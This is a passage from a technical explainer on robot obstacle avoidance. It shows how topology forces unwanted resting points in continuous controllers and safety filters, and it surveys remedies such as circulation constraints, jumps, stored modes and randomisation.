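These rooms have corners, which the theorem of de Sa and Ames excludes. *The Bolzano mean-value theorem and partial differential equations* (Kryszewski and Siemianowski, 2016) states a version that covers them. For an empty box, this version reduces to the Poincaré–Miranda theorem, by which a continuous velocity that never points outward on any face is zero somewhere in the box.

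A region with one hole has Euler characteristic 0, so the theorem does not apply. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, state that a region with a smooth boundary has a continuous velocity field that points inward on the boundary and is never zero if and only if its Euler characteristic is 0. A robot that can move in any direction can therefore stay in such a region without ever stopping. If its directions are restricted, other tests may still apply. Kvalheim (2023), in *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, describes one for stabilising a set, and it makes no assumption about the Euler characteristic.

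In three dimensions, each ball-shaped obstacle floating in the room adds 1 to the Euler characteristic instead of subtracting 1. The total is never zero, so there is still a resting point even with one such obstacle.

Kvalheim and Koditschek also study a two-wheeled robot that can drive and turn but cannot slide sideways. It films an experiment at the origin, so it must stay within a certain range of distances from the origin and face within 90 degrees of it. It must also avoid n obstacles. The set of allowed states has Euler characteristic −n. If there is at least one obstacle, no continuous controller with unique trajectories can move the robot from every boundary state straight into the interior. Roughly, if such a controller existed, subtracting a tiny sideways velocity from its velocity would leave one that still points inward at the boundary. Because the Euler characteristic is not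 zero, the resulting velocity would be zero at some state. There the controller's velocity would equal the sideways velocity, which the robot cannot produce. The robot can still stay safe by standing still, but at the boundary it then has no margin against drift.

### Stable resting points that a filter adds

A saddle traps almost no starts, but a safety filter can add stable resting points, which trap whole areas.

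Suppose the original controller heads straight for the goal, with u = (3, 0) − p, and the filter changes the command only when the robot touches the block. On the left face, the filter removes the rightward part of the command and leaves (0, −p2). The robot slides to (−1, 0), the middle of the face, and stays there. This happens from every start whose straight line to the goal meets the interior of the left face. These starts cover 12 of the 96 square units of safe floor.

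*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that unwanted resting points lie only on the boundary. For a single integrator with the usual filter, they occur where the original command is directed into the obstacle at a right angle to its surface. The filter removes that entire command, so the robot stops. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability from the Choice of Control Barrier* (2024) proves that using a different barrier function for the same safe set does not change the resting points.

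*A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees* (2025) classifies such points by curvature, which determines whether they are stable. For a controller that heads straight for the goal, stability depends on how sharply the obstacle's surface bends compared with the circle around the goal that passes through the resting point. If the surface bends more sharply than the circle, a small step sideways along it brings the robot closer to the goal, so the robot keeps going and the point is a saddle. If the surface is flat, a step sideways takes the robot farther from the goal, so it slides back and the point is stable.

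A round obstacle can also trap the robot if the original controller does not head straight for the goal. In an example from Notomista and Saveriano, the goal is the origin and the controller sets the velocity to (−6x1, −x2), so it pulls six times as strongly horizontally as vertically per unit distance. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 3). At a small angle φ from the top of the disc, the horizontal pull moves the robot along the surface towards the top at a speed of about 6φ, while the vertical pull moves it away from the top at about 4φ. The top, (0, 4), is therefore stable, whereas it would be a saddle if the pulls were equally strong per unit distance.

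For a bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues find that the number of unwanted resting points is odd, and that if there are 2l − 1 of them, l are saddles. If we round the block's corners slightly, our example has three: the stable one on the left face and a saddle near each end of that face. The indices of these three points and the goal add up to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as the Poincaré–Hopf theorem requires. Changing the original controller does not always remove the stable unwanted point, and Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle where every controller that stabilises the goal leaves one after filtering.

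### Removing the stable ones

Gonçalves, Krishnamurthy and colleagues add a second constraint to the filter in *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function* (2023). Near an obstacle, the robot must also move along the obstacle's surface in a fixed direction, such as anticlockwise, at no less than a set speed. At (−1, 0), our robot would have to go down and around the block.

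This controller is continuous except where the distance function has no usable gradient, so another resting point must remain. It lies where the original command directly opposes the circulation, at the distance where the new constraint begins to require motion. In our room, with smooth distance contours, it would be near the block's upper right corner. The method is harder to use in three dimensions because, by the hairy ball theorem, no continuous rule can assign a non-zero direction along the surface to every point of a sphere.

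Notomista and Saveriano instead transform the space so that every obstacle becomes a ball. The balls then move and shrink to avoid the point that represents the robot, and the program converts the result back into a command. Notomista and Saveriano show that only a set of configurations with measure zero can lead to deadlock.

If the obstacles are well separated and curved enough, smoothing the correction is sufficient for the robot to reach the goal from almost every start. Smaili and Berkane (2024) prove this in *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* for a controller that gradually removes the part of the command pointing towards an obstacle as the robot approaches it. An earlier, discontinuous version could have saddles that trapped the robot from more than a negligible set of starts.

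A robot can circle near an obstacle forever even if its controller has no unwanted resting points. Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, call this dysfunctional circulation and find it mainly around concave obstacles. They add a constraint that guides the robot along the obstacle's surface, and prove that the robot reaches the goal under their assumptions. By the ring argument, a controller that succeeds from every start around an obstacle cannot be a continuous function of position alone. Xue and Figueroa's proof uses a hybrid Lyapunov function, a measure of progress that allows for switching.

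### Averaging two safe manoeuvres

Suppose a network learns from experts who steer the robot around the block. At (−3, 0), half of them command (3, 2) for one second and the others (3, −2). The first command takes the robot to (0, 2), above the block, and the second to (0, −2), below it. Both paths are safe. A network trained to minimise the mean squared error learns the average command, (3, 0), which takes the robot to the centre of the block.

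The problem remains even if the experts always agree. If they pass above the block from every start with p2 > 0 and below it from every start with p2 < 0, their command jumps at p2 = 0. A continuous network's command cannot jump, so somewhere in between it steers straight ahead.

Zou and colleagues found this in reinforcement learning, where the network learns from rewards instead of experts. They trained a simulated car to pass an obstacle on its path, and started it 1 cm to the left of the centre line, exactly on it, and 1 cm to the right. Near the centre, the continuous controllers steered straight ahead. One of them had seemed safe in ordinary evaluations because the dangerous starts lay in a strip less than a centimetre wide. On a real robot moving at 0.3 m/s, a continuous controller avoided a square obstacle when the robot started to one side, but hit it when the robot started in the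 centre.

This collision came from training one continuous function to choose the better side from every start. It was not topologically necessary, because the starts did not surround the obstacle. A continuous controller that always passed on the left would have been safe, though its route from starts on the right would have been longer. Zou and colleagues also describe this alternative.

A safety filter can prevent the collision, but if the filter is continuous, so is the combined controller. The system may then stop in front of the obstacle.

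### Cuts, jumps, memory and chance

The designer can keep the continuous network by giving up a few starting positions. In our room, the designer can treat the strip between the left wall and the block where |p2| < 0.05 as part of the obstacle. The remaining floor has no hole, so a continuous controller can bring the robot to the goal from all of it, passing above the block from one side of the strip and below it from the other. This removes 0.4 square units of floor, and the usual boundary check still applies. A narrower strip requires a network whose output changes more steeply, because the command must change direction within the strip's width. With position errors, the strip must also be more than twice as wide as the largest error, or the same position reading could come from either side.

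Another option is to let the command jump. The network that Zou and colleagues propose outputs several candidate commands with probabilities, and the controller uses the most probable one. In their robot test, this controller avoided the obstacle from every start. ShardNet's choice of a polytope can produce the same kind of jump. A verifier then has to check each candidate wherever the controller might select it, including the boundary where the choice changes. If ReLU networks compute the candidates and their scores, the regions where each candidate is selected are unions of polytopes, so the exact methods still work. Reachability programs split any set that crosses the boundary, as they did earlier to remove the false alarm.

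Near the line where the controller jumps, a position error can make it select either command. An attacker who controls the error can make the robot alternate between up and down without moving sideways. The theorem that Kryszewski and Siemianowski state also covers this case. If the velocity at a jump can be any average of the velocities on either side, a region with non-zero Euler characteristic again has a resting point.

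The controller can avoid this alternation by storing its choice, "above" or "below". It changes from above to below only when p2 falls under −0.5, and back only when p2 exceeds 0.5, so errors smaller than 0.5 cannot make it switch back and forth. Smaili and Berkane cite several hybrid controllers of this kind that reach the goal from every start. The verifier has to check each mode on all the states where it can be active, and confirm that every switch leads to a state the new mode can handle. With one stored choice for each of ten obstacles, there could be 1,024 combinations, although most obstacles are usually too far away to matter.

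The stored choice must be able to jump. The ring argument still applies to a recurrent network that updates its memory continuously and always starts from the same memory, because the ring of starts still moves continuously. It also applies to a controller that varies continuously with time. Kvalheim and Koditschek mention time-varying control as a remedy for systems such as the two-wheeled robot, but it does not remove this obstruction.

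A controller can also choose a side at random. It must store the choice, because if it chose again every few milliseconds, the upward and downward commands would largely cancel out. A proof that covers every run must check both choices, which takes about as much work as checking two stored modes. A proof that doesn't check both gives only a probability of safety. Small random disturbances can also push a robot off a saddle, but a robot pushed off a stable resting point such as (−1, 0) slides back unless the disturbance carries it past the end of the face.
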